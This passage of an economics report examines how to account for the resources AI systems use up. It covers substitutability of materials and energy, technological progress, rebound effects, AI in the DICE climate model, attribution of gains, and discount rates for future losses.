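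Cohen and colleagues consider the Canadian figures the most reliable of those they reviewed, but say the figures are so low that these industries could not easily adapt to a large rise in energy prices. The last two rows come from *How substitutable is natural capital?* (Markandya and Galinato, 2007). Comparisons between countries are risky because countries also differ in regulation and much else, so the high figure for land deserves little weight.

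The review gives nine reasons to distrust most of the estimates. Many of the data predate the energy crisis of 1973, for instance, and many studies can't separate substitution from technical change. Elasticities are also hard to estimate for the resources that matter most here, the atmosphere and many ecosystems. Firms pay little or nothing to use them and have rarely had to economise on them, so there is hardly any behaviour to estimate from.

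Cohen and colleagues judge from case studies that substitutability is low to moderate. In industry, energy use per unit of output has been falling by about 1 to 1.5% a year, yet total energy use rose by 79% between 1973 and 2014. The rise in total use is better evidence of growing demand than of low substitutability, since an industry can replace energy quite easily and still use more of it by expanding.

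The elasticity also depends on scale and time. A coal-fired power station can't burn anything else without huge investment, but a whole grid can switch to other kinds of power station over some years. Applying a single power station's elasticity to the grid will therefore overstate the loss, and applying a long-run elasticity to next month will understate it. *Valuation of natural capital under uncertain substitutability* models the elasticity as changing unpredictably over time. For a sector-wide total, repeating the calculation with elasticities of 0.5, 1 and 2 is safer than choosing a single value.

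### Materials in chips and servers

A modern computer chip contains more than 60 elements, according to Graedel and colleagues. Developers could avoid some of the scarcer materials in AI hardware, usually at some cost in performance or price:

| Material and use | Possible substitute | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copper in a data centre's power cables | Aluminium | Conducts about 60% as well, so the cables have to be thicker |
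| Gold wires inside chip packages | Copper wires | Corrode more easily and are harder to attach |
| Tantalum in capacitors | Ceramic or aluminium capacitors | Engineers may have to redesign the circuit |
| Rare-earth magnets in hard disks | Flash memory | Costs more per byte and needs memory-chip factories |

Replacing a material in the chip itself is harder. *A self-reliance framework for identifying strategic advanced materials* gives the example of platinum diselenide, which could replace indium oxide in a transistor, with charge moving through it about as easily, if it suits the rest of the device and the manufacturing process. Nobody has yet found a way to combine these conditions into one measure of substitutability. This substitution would also replace indium with platinum, which is itself scarce.

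This table shows what an AI developer could have avoided using, but to estimate what other people lose, the analyst has to look at their uses. Later buyers of copper will want it for motors, wiring and pipes, and Graedel and colleagues' ratings suggest that many of them will have to accept something worse. Gold is different because most of it goes into jewellery, bars and coins. A later electronics maker who can't get newly mined gold could buy some of that gold, or use copper wires. The gold in a server may therefore take fewer options from others than its depletion score suggests, while the copper may take more.

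### Power from gas, nuclear plants and solar panels

Burning gas for a data centre takes a fuel from later users, but they can heat their homes with heat pumps and get their electricity from other sources. A study of 26 countries between 1995 and 2009 found that clean and dirty energy were fairly substitutable, which Cohen and colleagues regard as one of the few reliable results in this field. The carbon dioxide causes the larger loss, because no other resource can replace a stable climate.

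Uranium has few civilian uses apart from power stations, so the fuel a nuclear plant uses would mostly have gone to other reactors. The plant's neighbours are more likely to miss its electricity, if they had been buying it, or the water it uses for cooling during a drought.

Solar panels occupy land and contain metals. *Toward carbon neutrality*, a study of China's power system, counts 15 critical minerals that solar power depends on, compared with eight for wind, five for coal and three for gas, and infers that substitutes are harder to find for renewable energy. The count alone doesn't establish this, since it leaves out how much of each mineral a panel needs and whether any of the minerals has a good substitute. A panel produces electricity for decades with the same metal, while a gas plant burns its fuel, so the account can list the panel's metal as occupied, like the metal in working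 servers, and the gas as depleted.

### Whether AI's own output can replace what it uses

A developer may argue that its AI system will more than replace the resources it consumed, for example by finding new materials or helping farmers save water. In Daly's terms, a trained model is more like a cook than an ingredient. It can help people waste less copper or water, but its text and designs can't carry current or irrigate a field. Stiglitz could reply that people want light and food, which better designs provide with less material. Both views allow for some saving, and the amount depends on how much waste there is to remove.

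The claim is easiest to test for a specific use. Suppose a data centre pumps 100 million litres a year from an aquifer, and its owner offers local farmers an AI system that controls irrigation. Researchers could give the system to a random half of the farms and compare how much each group pumps and harvests. If the farms with the system pump 60 million litres a year less in total for the same harvest, the owner can claim to have replaced 60% of the water. The figure would be lower if farmers used the saved water to plant more land, or if a simple timer would have saved 20 million litres anyway. Water saved in another river basin would not refill this aquifer.

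New materials take longer to test. An AI system might propose a conductor that contains no copper, but the material would replace copper only once manufacturers could make it affordably and people used it in motors or cables. The analyst would also have to estimate when engineers would have found the material without the AI system. *Sustainable metals* predicts that most of the solutions that can scale up in the two to three decades left for ending emissions will involve switching between existing materials rather than inventing new ones. An AI system could speed up that switching too, for example by helping an engineer redesign a motor for aluminium windings. Until somebody measures the copper saved, the account should list the possible saving separately and deduct nothing for it.

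### Recording substitutes use by use

The tungsten table is a good model for an account because it gives each use its own row. *An Overview of Potential Alternatives for the Multiple Uses* takes a similar approach to PFAS, a large group of long-lasting synthetic chemicals. For each application, it rates the alternatives by how they would change performance and whether they are on the market. An account of foreclosed options also needs to record how long switching takes, how much it costs, and what resources the substitute uses up.

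Suppose that one data centre's pumping dries up a village's wells, and that an AI agent elsewhere books every free GPU in a region. With invented figures, the entries might be:

| Use that people lose | Best substitute | Performance | Time to switch | Cost | What the substitute uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drinking and cooking | Water by tanker | Good | 2 days | €10 per household per month | Another district's reservoir |
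| Watering 40 vegetable plots | Deeper shared well and drip irrigation | Enough for 30 plots | 6 months | €400 per plot | The same aquifer |
| Fishing in a spring-fed pond | None | None | Never | None | Nothing |
| A research group's simulations | Older GPUs in another region | Adequate but slower | 3 days | 30% more | Other customers' turn |

The analyst can then work out what people still lose. Over five years, the villagers would lose 40 × 5 = 200 plot-years of vegetables if they had no substitute. With the new well they lose all 40 plots for half a year and ten plots for the remaining four and a half years:

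40 × 0.5 + 10 × 4.5 = 65 plot-years

Equipping the other 30 plots costs €12,000, and the account should state who pays. If the villagers can't afford it and nobody else pays, the loss is still 200 plot-years, even though the equipment is sold in the next town. The deeper well also lowers the aquifer further, so the analyst has to check whether the water will last the five years.

The last row can also help the agent's operator decide how many GPUs to let it book. The agent should leave some free if the research group can't get GPUs elsewhere before its deadline, but a group that can switch in an hour loses little.

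Each entry needs a date, because substitutes can become scarce too. *Mining of primary raw materials as the critical foundation of ‘sustainable’ metals* warns that an alloy chosen to avoid one scarce metal may contain another that later runs short, and that a choice made one year can increase the risk the next. The analyst should also add up the demand for any substitute that appears in several rows. If ten accounts each assume that the people affected will switch to the same reservoir, somebody has to check that it holds enough for all of them.

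## Allowing for technological change

Suppose a data centre pumps a million litres from an aquifer that farmers would otherwise have saved for 2060. Growing a kilogram of tomatoes takes 100 litres of water today, but better pipes and sensors will cut that to 50 litres by 2060. The lost water would have grown 10 tonnes of tomatoes today and 20 tonnes in 2060, so better technology doubles the loss. But the farmers will also get twice as many tomatoes from the water they still have, so they may miss those 20 tonnes less than they would miss 10 tonnes now.

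Which effect is stronger depends on how fast the value of one more kilogram falls as tomatoes become more plentiful. If doubling the harvest halves that value, the two effects cancel. If the value falls to a quarter, the loss is half what it would be without the new technology. But if the farmers can export any amount at a fixed price, the value doesn't fall and the loss doubles.

### How much progress adds to sustainable consumption

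Weitzman (1997), in *Sustainability and Technical Progress*, worked out how much technological progress adds to what an economy can sustain. He started from green net national product, a country's yearly output minus both the wear on its machines and buildings and the value of the natural resources it used up. He defined sustainable consumption as the constant yearly amount that has the same present value as everything people will actually consume.

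In 1976 Weitzman had shown that the two amounts are equal if technology never improves and markets price every resource correctly. With progress, sustainable consumption is higher by a premium:

premium = λ ÷ (r − g)

Here r is the real return on capital, g is the growth rate of green net national product, and λ is the growth in output from better technology rather than more capital.

The formula is easiest to follow for an economy that grows steadily. Let green net national product be 100 this year, with Weitzman's rough figures for the United States: λ = 1%, r = 5% and g = 2.5%. Product will rise by 2.5 next year. Technology supplies 1 of that, so the other 1.5 has to be the return on new investment. At 5%, earning 1.5 takes an investment of 30, which leaves 70 for consumption. Consumption also grows by 2.5% a year, so its present value is

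70 ÷ (5% − 2.5%) = 2,800

A constant amount with the same present value is 5% of 2,800, or 140. Sustainable consumption is therefore 40% above green net national product, as the formula predicts. In symbols, with Y for green net national product, people invest Y × (g − λ) ÷ r and consume the rest. Multiplying that consumption by r ÷ (r − g) gives

sustainable consumption = Y × (r − g + λ) ÷ (r − g) = Y × (1 + λ ÷ (r − g))

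Weitzman's own proof also covers uneven growth, with weighted averages in place of the constant rates.

He compared the 40% with the usual deductions for environmental damage and depletion, which he put at about 2% of American output, and concluded that sustainability depends more on forecasts of technology than on these deductions. The table shows how sensitive the premium is to the forecast.

| Technology (λ) | Return (r) | Growth (g) | Consumption this year, out of 100 | Sustainable consumption | Premium |
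| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5% | 2.5% | 70 | 140 | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 4% | 60 | 300 | 200% |
| 2% | 5% | 4.9% | 42 | 2,100 | 2,000% |
| 2% | 5% | 5% | 40 | No finite amount | None |
| 2% | 6.5% | 4% | 69 | 180 | 80% |
| 2% | 8% | 4% | 75 | 150 | 50% |

When the growth rate g reaches the rate of return r, consumption grows as fast as discounting shrinks it, so the present value is infinite and the formula no longer applies. Long before that, the result depends almost entirely on the small gap between r and g.

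Weitzman assumed a fixed return, but r is unlikely to stay at 5% if growth rises from 2.5% to 4%. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them a higher return. Economists describe this link with the Ramsey rule. Better technology also raises r by making new machines more profitable. In the last two rows, r rises by 1.5 and 3 percentage points, and most of the 200% premium disappears.

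Sustainable consumption is also a weighted average, so it is a poor guide to what any particular generation consumes. In the first row, if all consumption stopped after a century, the figure would fall only from 140 to about 129. Weitzman warned that nobody should feel at ease projecting today's rates indefinitely, and that his calculation assumes an economy that already deals with pollution optimally. Unpriced carbon dioxide emissions violate this assumption. He also noted that λ can be negative for an exporting country whose goods lose value relative to its imports. This could happen to a copper exporter if engineers elsewhere found a good substitute for copper.

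An analyst shouldn't deduct the premium from the losses an AI system causes. Later people would have had nearly all of this progress without the system, so it belongs in the baseline. The premium still helps to show how well off they may be, which affects how much a given loss will hurt them.

### AI gets cheaper faster than other technologies

Progress in AI is much faster than progress in the economy as a whole. Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the progress in AI for the research group Epoch AI in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about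 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

The cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance before competition drives the price down. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a five- to tenfold yearly fall and attributes it to economic forces as well as better hardware and algorithms.

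These are falls in price, and the amount of electricity and metal used for each answer may fall much less. If a company charges 13 cents for an answer that takes half a cent of electricity, and competition cuts the price to 1 cent, the answer is 13 times cheaper but uses as much electricity as before. An analyst therefore needs meter readings to find out how much the energy used per answer has fallen.

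The fall in AI's cost also matters mainly to people who want to use AI. Someone who needs copper for a motor or water for a field depends on technologies that improve far more slowly. By Roodman and Bye's comparison, AI's cost has fallen 18 times as fast as the cost of lithium batteries, and 54 times as fast as the cost of electricity fell in the century up to 1973.

### When it pays to wait

If next year's methods will get more from each unit of a resource, a developer may do better to wait for them. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* works this out for researchers who have a fixed budget and want a long calculation finished as early as possible. It assumes that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, which means that it grows by a factor of e (about 2.72) every 26 months. If the job would take T months on today's computer and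 the researchers wait s months before buying one, then

total time = s + T × e^(−s/26)

The total time spent waiting and computing is smallest when researchers wait s = 26 × ln(T ÷ 26) months, where T is the number of months the job would take if started now. Waiting therefore helps only if the job would take longer than 26 months. A five-year job finishes about a year earlier if the researchers first wait 22 months. *Computational Asteroseismology* applies the rule to its own calculations, which were short enough to start at once. If AI's speed improved as fast as its price has fallen, the 26-month threshold would drop to under five months.

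In an account of other people's options, the amount of resources a job uses matters more than its finishing date. Suppose training a model takes 100 units of gas this year, and the amount halves with each year of delay. Waiting one year saves 50 units, a second year saves another 25, and a third saves 12.5. If a year without the model is as bad for its users as losing 20 units of gas is for other people, the developer should wait two years.

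The conclusion is different when the aim is to get as much as possible out of a fixed stock. If the number of answers an AI system can produce from a cubic metre of gas doubles every year, waiting another year always yields more answers, so nobody ever burns the gas. The economist Tjalling Koopmans called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". In a model where people save for later generations, he found that a best plan exists if planners weigh every generation's well-being equally, but not if they give later generations more weight.

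In practice there are good reasons to stop waiting for better technology before using a resource. People alive now have needs too, and improvement eventually slows. Like Hotelling's mine owner, people have to compare keeping a stock with using it now and investing the proceeds. A stock can also lose its value, as gas might if heat pumps and solar panels replace it. Finally, engineers learn by building and running AI systems, so if every developer waited for better methods, those methods might never arrive.

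The case for waiting applies only to resources that people can keep. Leaving midday solar power or a GPU-hour unused does nothing for people in 2060. A battery or a reservoir can store part of a flow for a while, but otherwise a developer who can choose should use surplus solar power now and leave the gas in the ground.

### Waiting for the universe to cool

*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) extends the case for waiting to its extreme in a hypothesis about alien civilisations. The hypothesis is a possible answer to the Fermi question, which asks why we see no aliens if the universe has had plenty of time to produce them. The argument starts from Landauer's limit, the physical law that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant.

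Empty space is now about three degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years, the expansion of the universe will have cooled it to around 10⁻³⁰ degrees, and a joule will then be enough to erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. At that point, the energy in the Earth's mass could power more computation than burning the whole observable universe could now. A civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible would therefore collect resources and then aestivate, or lie dormant until the universe cools, which on this view is why we see no aliens.

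This version avoids endless postponement because space eventually stops getting colder. After that, waiting longer gains nothing, and slow physical decay damages the civilisation's machines and data. Sandberg and colleagues also consider the energy that stars radiate during the wait. A typical star radiates only about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime, so a civilisation that could turn matter into energy would lose little by letting the stars burn.

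Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reply in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that the resource to save is negentropy rather than energy, because negentropy limits computation. Negentropy measures how far a system is from complete disorder. One bit of it erases one bit of error, whatever the temperature of space.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel argue that Sandberg and colleagues implicitly assume that a computer can get rid of disorder only by releasing heat into space. But a civilisation could instead run an engine between a hot object and a cooler one, using the engine's power to erase bits and pushing the disorder into the cooler object, until both reached the same temperature. How many bits it could erase depends on how different the two temperatures were at the start, not on when it ran the engine.

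Waiting would help only once the civilisation controlled all the matter it could reach and had used up every temperature difference within it. Its remaining matter would then all be at one temperature, and it could run an engine only on the difference between that matter and colder space. If it used each tiny drop in the temperature of space as it came, it would gain almost nothing, whereas waiting for the lowest temperature would allow a vast number of bit erasures. Bennett and colleagues doubt that waiting would help even then in a more realistic model of the universe.

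Their reply implies that aliens today have no thermodynamic reason to sleep. The same objection applies to ordinary resources, because waiting helps only if progress eases whatever limits their use. Better software can get more answers from a kilowatt-hour, but copper will conduct electricity no better in 2060 than it does now, so a tonne saved until then will make about as many power cables as it would today.

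### Rebound

Greater efficiency leaves more for other people only if users don't take up all the savings themselves. If an answer needs a tenth of the electricity it did before, a service that used 100 units would use 10 for the same number of answers. But if cheaper answers lead people to ask for five times as many, the service uses 50 units and saves 50 instead of the expected 90. This loss of expected savings is called the rebound effect. If people ask for more than ten times as many answers, total use rises, as in the Jevons paradox.

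*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* looked for a rebound effect in the training of 234 AI models. Between 2013 and 2025, graphics cards' computing power per watt rose exponentially, but so did the energy use, carbon emissions and metal depletion from training a model. Developers who used more efficient cards tended to use more energy in total. Carbon emissions from training would have kept rising even if the carbon intensity of electricity had fallen by 25% a year since 2019. These trends fit a rebound effect but don't prove one, because developers might have trained larger models anyway as investors gave them more money.

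The companies' recent spending follows the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the group's findings, reports that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. Part of this growth would have happened without lower prices, since newer models can do things that older ones couldn't do at any price. Still, the IEA reported 50% growth for AI-focused data centres, so efficiency has not yet freed any electricity for other people.

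An operator who halves the electricity used per answer should check how many more answers people ask for before recording a saving. The extra answers may be worth having, and the account can list their benefits, but the electricity they use is no longer available to anyone else.

### AI in a model of the economy and the climate

AI can also increase resource use outside data centres, because a richer economy buys more of most things. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and climate. In DICE, economic output causes emissions, emissions warm the climate, and warming reduces output. In the new version, DICE-AI, part of each year's output goes into building AI, which speeds up productivity growth and lets machines do more of the work. Each dollar of AI equipment causes more emissions than a dollar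 of other equipment, but AI also helps the rest of the economy emit less and adapt to a warmer climate.

Nobody knows how much growth AI will cause, so Ye and colleagues compared two assumptions: a modest effect like that of earlier information technology, and an effect like that of an industrial revolution.

| | Standard DICE | AI like earlier information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
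| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly growth in output per person by 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes of carbon dioxide) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra warming by 2100 | None | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Share of AI's gains that climate costs offset, with weak climate policy | None | About a fifth | About a quarter |
| The same, with warming kept below 2°C | None | 10.6% | 3.0% |
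| The same, with the best carbon tax | None | 3.6% | 1.1% |

The emissions and warming figures assume weak climate policy, with a carbon price of $6 a tonne in 2020 that rises by 2.5% a year. Under this policy, an AI industrial revolution brings total warming to 4.2°C by 2100.

To calculate the offsets, Ye and colleagues modelled an ideal world that has AI's benefits but only the warming of the standard model. They measured AI's gain by comparing this ideal world with one without the additional AI. They measured AI's climate cost by comparing the ideal world with worlds where AI also adds to warming. Their results imply gains worth about 8% of consumption in the modest case and 87% in the revolutionary one. In the revolutionary case, the climate costs equal a permanent loss of 23% of consumption under weak policy but only 1% under the best carbon tax. The 2°C limit offsets more of the gains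 than the tax does, partly because the figures for the limit include the cost of cutting emissions.

AI adds to emissions through the wider economic growth it causes as well as through its data centres. In the modest case, its computing adds 9.9 billion tonnes a year by 2100 and the growth adds 12.8 billion. An inventory of data centres would miss the emissions from growth. In the revolutionary case, computing is the larger source, with 40.4 billion tonnes compared with 21.2 billion from growth. The savings that AI brings elsewhere reduce these totals but don't cancel them. To cancel them, AI would have to cut the carbon emitted per unit of world output by about 28% in the modest case and 90% in the revolutionary one.

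Climate policy makes AI more profitable in the model, because climate damage reduces the return on AI investment. Keeping warming below 2°C raises the best level of AI investment in 2100 from 5.1% to 12.7% of output in the revolutionary case. If the model is roughly right, a developer who expects AI to transform the economy therefore has a reason to support a carbon tax.

The growth rates are assumptions, though, and the revolutionary one rests on an analogy with past industrial revolutions. The results also depend heavily on how much damage the model attributes to each degree of warming. A world growing by 4.1% a year seems unlikely to keep such a weak climate policy until warming reaches 4.2°C, so the offset of a quarter is better read as a warning than as a forecast. DICE-AI also leaves out income distribution, so in its results one person's higher income can make up for another's flooded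 home.

### How much of the growth one system can claim

Even if AI makes later people 8% richer, the developer of a single model can claim only part of the gain. On an attributional approach, a model that does 1% of the world's AI computing is assigned 1% of AI's gains and 1% of its burdens. These shares add up to the total, but a model that writes advertisements gets as much credit as one that uses the same amount of computing to design better batteries.

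A consequential analyst would credit the model only with its lead over competitors. Suppose it finds a motor design that saves 1,000 tonnes of copper a year, and a competitor's model would have found the same design nine months later. The developer can claim 750 tonnes, no matter how long manufacturers use the design. Roodman and Bye's figures suggest that such leads are often short, since cheaper models soon match a given score.

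Burdens have to be measured against the same baseline as benefits. If a model uses 100 gigawatt-hours a year and competitors would have used 80 to serve the same people, its consequential burden is 20 gigawatt-hours. But its benefit is only the amount by which its answers are better than the competitors' would have been. A developer who instead claims a full share of AI's gains also has to count the same share of AI's electricity use.

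Consequential credits may not add up to the total for AI as a whole. If ten companies offer nearly identical models, losing any one of them would matter little, so each company can claim almost nothing, even though losing all ten might matter a great deal. If a new material depends on two models and neither could have found it alone, both developers can claim the whole saving. The baseline should therefore exclude all of these models when assessing the whole sector, but only one developer's models when assessing that developer.

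Analysts can also count the same progress twice, because ordinary growth forecasts already include some of AI's effects. Ye and colleagues avoid this by estimating how much AI the standard DICE forecast implies and counting only the effect of AI beyond that. Similarly, an analyst who has already lowered the estimated loss from using copper because later motors will need less of it should not also credit the AI system with designing those motors.

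## Discounting losses that fall in the future

When a data centre drains an aquifer that refills slowly, some of the farmers who will miss the water have not been born yet. Economists usually discount a loss in 2076 when adding it to one next summer. They give two reasons. People prefer to have good things sooner, and people in the future will probably be richer, so a dollar will matter less to them.

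The Ramsey rule, which goes back to a 1928 article by the mathematician Frank Ramsey, adds the two effects together:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate and g is the yearly growth in consumption per person. The rate of pure time preference, δ (delta), is the yearly rate at which well-being counts for less only because it comes later. η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

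Suppose g is 2% and η is 2. People will consume 2% more next year, so an extra dollar will be worth 1 ÷ 1.02² of what it is worth now, or about 4% less. Adding a δ of 1.5% gives a discount rate of 5.5%. These figures exclude inflation, and the British finance ministry's guidance, *Discounting* (HM Treasury, 2026), warns analysts not to add it to the rate.

### Stern and Nordhaus on the same loss

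The best-known dispute over these numbers followed Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British government. Stern set δ at 0.1%, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, and otherwise gave every generation equal weight. William Nordhaus, who created the DICE model, chose values that matched the returns investors earn. The table applies both sets of values to a loss of $1 million in 50 years. It first uses the growth each economist expected, and then 4.1%, the growth rate that Ye and colleagues' strong AI scenario reaches in 2100.

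| | δ | η | g | r | Present value of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $500,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2.0% | 5.5% | $69,000 |
| Stern, strong AI growth | 0.1% | 1 | 4.1% | 4.2% | $128,000 |
| Nordhaus, strong AI growth | 1.5% | 2 | 4.1% | 9.7% | $10,000 |

Impatience (δ) explains only about a third of the gap between the two original rates. If Stern had used Nordhaus's δ and kept everything else the same, the loss would count as $251,000. The rest of the gap arises because Nordhaus expected people to be richer than Stern did, and thought a dollar would matter less to them then.

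In the last two rows, a developer's prediction that AI will make everyone rich also makes the losses from its own AI system count for less, by three-quarters with Stern's values and by six-sevenths with Nordhaus's. This is reasonable if the forecast is right and the later victims share in the growth. After 50 years at 4.1%, people would consume about 7.5 times as much as they do now, and a million dollars would matter less to them. But 4.1% is a rate for 2100, not an average for the next 50 years, so the table probably exaggerates the effect.

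### Losers who do not share in the growth

If the villagers who lose their well are no richer in 2076 than they are today, g is zero for them and r equals δ. The same loss then counts as $951,000 with Stern's δ and $475,000 with Nordhaus's, no matter how rich everyone else has become.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over people's work and the income goes to whoever controls the AI systems. Households with more wealth when the technology arrives control more of the automated labour. Average consumption could easily grow very fast in such an economy while people who own little gain nothing.

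An analyst could give each group of people its own discount rate. HM Treasury's guidance allows for this in aid projects, because growth and risk differ between countries. But Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the Treasury, prefer to keep one rate and give more weight to losses that fall on poorer people. Under their proposal, a dollar lost by one person counts 2.4 times as much as a dollar lost by someone with twice the income. The weights can change over time if one region falls behind another. Readers can then see what the analyst has assumed about who gets richer, which separate discount rates would hide.

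### Things that become scarcer as people get richer

Growth produces more phones and more films, but it does not produce more wetlands. As people get richer, they will therefore give up more of other things to keep a wetland. Economists allow for this by raising its value relative to other goods each year:

yearly rise in relative price = (growth of consumption − growth of the scarce good) ÷ σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between the scarce good and everything else people consume. Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year, the fish in a wetland decline by 0.5% a year, and σ is 0.5. The relative value of the fish then rises by (2% + 0.5%) ÷ 0.5 = 5% a year. At a discount rate of 3%, the loss of a day's fishing therefore counts for more the later it happens.

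The next table again uses a loss 50 years from now worth $1 million at today's values, but this time of something whose supply stays constant.

| Elasticity of substitution | Stern, g = 1.3% | Stern, g = 4.1% | Nordhaus, g = 2% | Nordhaus, g = 4.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No price change | $500,000 | $128,000 | $69,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 | $690,000 | $353,000 | $113,000 | $27,000 |
| 1 | $952,000 | $953,000 | $185,000 | $73,000 |
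| 0.5 | $1.8 million | $6.6 million | $489,000 | $502,000 |

With a constant supply, growth adds ηg to the discount rate and g ÷ σ to the yearly price rise. The two effects cancel when σ equals 1 ÷ η. If σ is lower, meaning the lost thing is harder to replace, faster growth makes the loss count for more. With Stern's values and an elasticity (σ) of 0.5, strong AI growth more than triples the loss. Expecting strong growth from AI can therefore justify a low figure for the gold in a server, but not for an irreplaceable natural spring.

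The effect is large in climate economics. When Drupp and Hänsel (2021) added it to DICE in *Relative Prices and Climate Policy*, their central estimate was equivalent to lowering δ by 0.6 percentage points, and the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more tonne, rose by more than 50%. Heckenhahn and Drupp (2024) point out that ecosystem services often grow much more slowly than market goods, and that some governments already allow for this, though with little empirical evidence. Freeman and Groom recommend raising the value of ecosystem services in line with income unless better evidence is available. In the formula, this means assuming a constant supply and an elasticity of 1.

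Some losses also grow with the economy. In Ye and colleagues' strong AI scenario with weak climate policy, the social cost of carbon reaches $425 a tonne in 2050, compared with $166 in standard DICE, even though people are richer in the AI scenario. Faster growth puts more output at risk and adds to warming. Under the best carbon tax, strong AI growth lowers the social cost of carbon in the near term and raises it later.

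### Whether to count later people's well-being for less

At a δ of 1.5%, one death today counts as much as 4.4 deaths a century from now. Ramsey thought such discounting indefensible and set δ to zero in his own analysis. An impatient person who spends too much at 30 is the one who has less at 60, but a generation that empties an aquifer leaves other people without the water. Stern reached a similar conclusion about large, irreversible transfers from the future to the present. In its February 2026 guidance, HM Treasury therefore asks for a second calculation without δ when a project lasts more than 50 years.

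One argument for a positive δ is that a value near zero can require absurd sacrifices from people alive now. In his comments on Stern's review, Partha Dasgupta gave the example of an economy in which capital always earns 4% and technology never improves. With Stern's values, the Ramsey rule makes the best growth rate (4% − 0.1%) ÷ 1 = 3.9%. Capital has to grow as fast as consumption, so people must reinvest 3.9 of every 4 dollars they earn, or 97.5% of their income. But Dasgupta blamed this result on Stern's η of 1 and had little objection to Stern's δ. Raising η to 2 halves the share of income people must reinvest without making anyone's well-being count for less because of their date of birth, and technological progress would lower it further.

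Some defenders of a positive δ appeal instead to what people want. Voters and investors prefer earlier benefits, and a government that ignores them puts a philosopher's judgment above theirs. Many people also feel they owe more to their own children than to strangers in 2300. Both arguments concern how much the present generation should give up. They are weaker reasons for reducing the recorded losses of other people, because the future farmers can't vote or buy bonds today. Freeman and Groom keep δ at 0.5%, relying partly on expert opinion because good evidence on social preferences is scarce. They want fairness between generations discussed separately. At that value of δ, impatience alone reduces a loss in 50 years by 22% and one in a century by 39%.

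### Lower rates for the distant future

In 1998 Weitzman argued that analysts who don't know the right discount rate should use a lower one for more distant dates. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5% and will stay the same forever. The analyst should average the two present values, not the two rates:

| Years until a $1 million loss | At 1% | At 5% | Average | Single rate that gives the average |
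| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $905,000 | $614,000 | $760,000 | 2.79% |
| 50 | $608,000 | $87,000 | $348,000 | 2.14% |
| 100 | $370,000 | $7,600 | $189,000 | 1.68% |
| 200 | $137,000 | $58 | $68,000 | 1.35% |

After two centuries, the 5% case contributes almost nothing to the average, so the equivalent rate approaches 1%.

The economist Christian Gollier replied in 2004 that the same method can give the opposite result. A dollar invested for a century grows to $2.70 at 1% and to about $131 at 5%. The average is about $67, equivalent to a rate of 4.3%, and this equivalent rate rises the longer the investor waits. The contradiction disappears once the analyst accounts for how much a dollar matters in each case, because people in a slow-growing economy are poorer and need it more. In 2010 Gollier and Weitzman together argued for declining rates.

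Freeman and Groom used British consumption data from 1830 to 2025 to estimate how steeply the discount rate should decline. They found that ordinary ups and downs in growth were too small and short-lived to justify much of a decline. But uncertainty about whether growth will settle at a permanently lower level justifies a decline of about 0.75 percentage points over a century.

The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a developer sees a 90% chance of strong economic growth from AI and a 10% chance of ordinary growth. With Stern's parameter values, a $1 million loss in 50 years counts as $165,000 today, compared with $128,000 if strong growth were certain. The ordinary-growth case accounts for 30% of the $165,000, even though it has only a 10% chance of happening.

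### Interest rates as evidence on AI growth

The Ramsey rule can also be used to check a growth forecast, because interest rates should rise when people expect to be much richer. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) explains that rates should rise even on US government bonds, which have no direct connection with AI. Rates should also rise if people fear that AI will kill everyone, since they would have little reason to save.

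In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates were low for loans of 30 to 50 years. They concluded that either AI would probably not transform the economy within that time, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would. They developed the argument later that year in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*.

Real interest rates are still far below what strong AI growth would imply. Freeman and Groom report that inflation-protected British government bonds yielded 1.7% over ten years and 2.2% over 30 years in June 2026. A rate of 2.2% corresponds to growth of 2.1% a year with Stern's δ and η, but only 0.35% with Nordhaus's. Sustained growth of 4.1% would require a rate of 4.2% with Stern's values or 9.7% with Nordhaus's.

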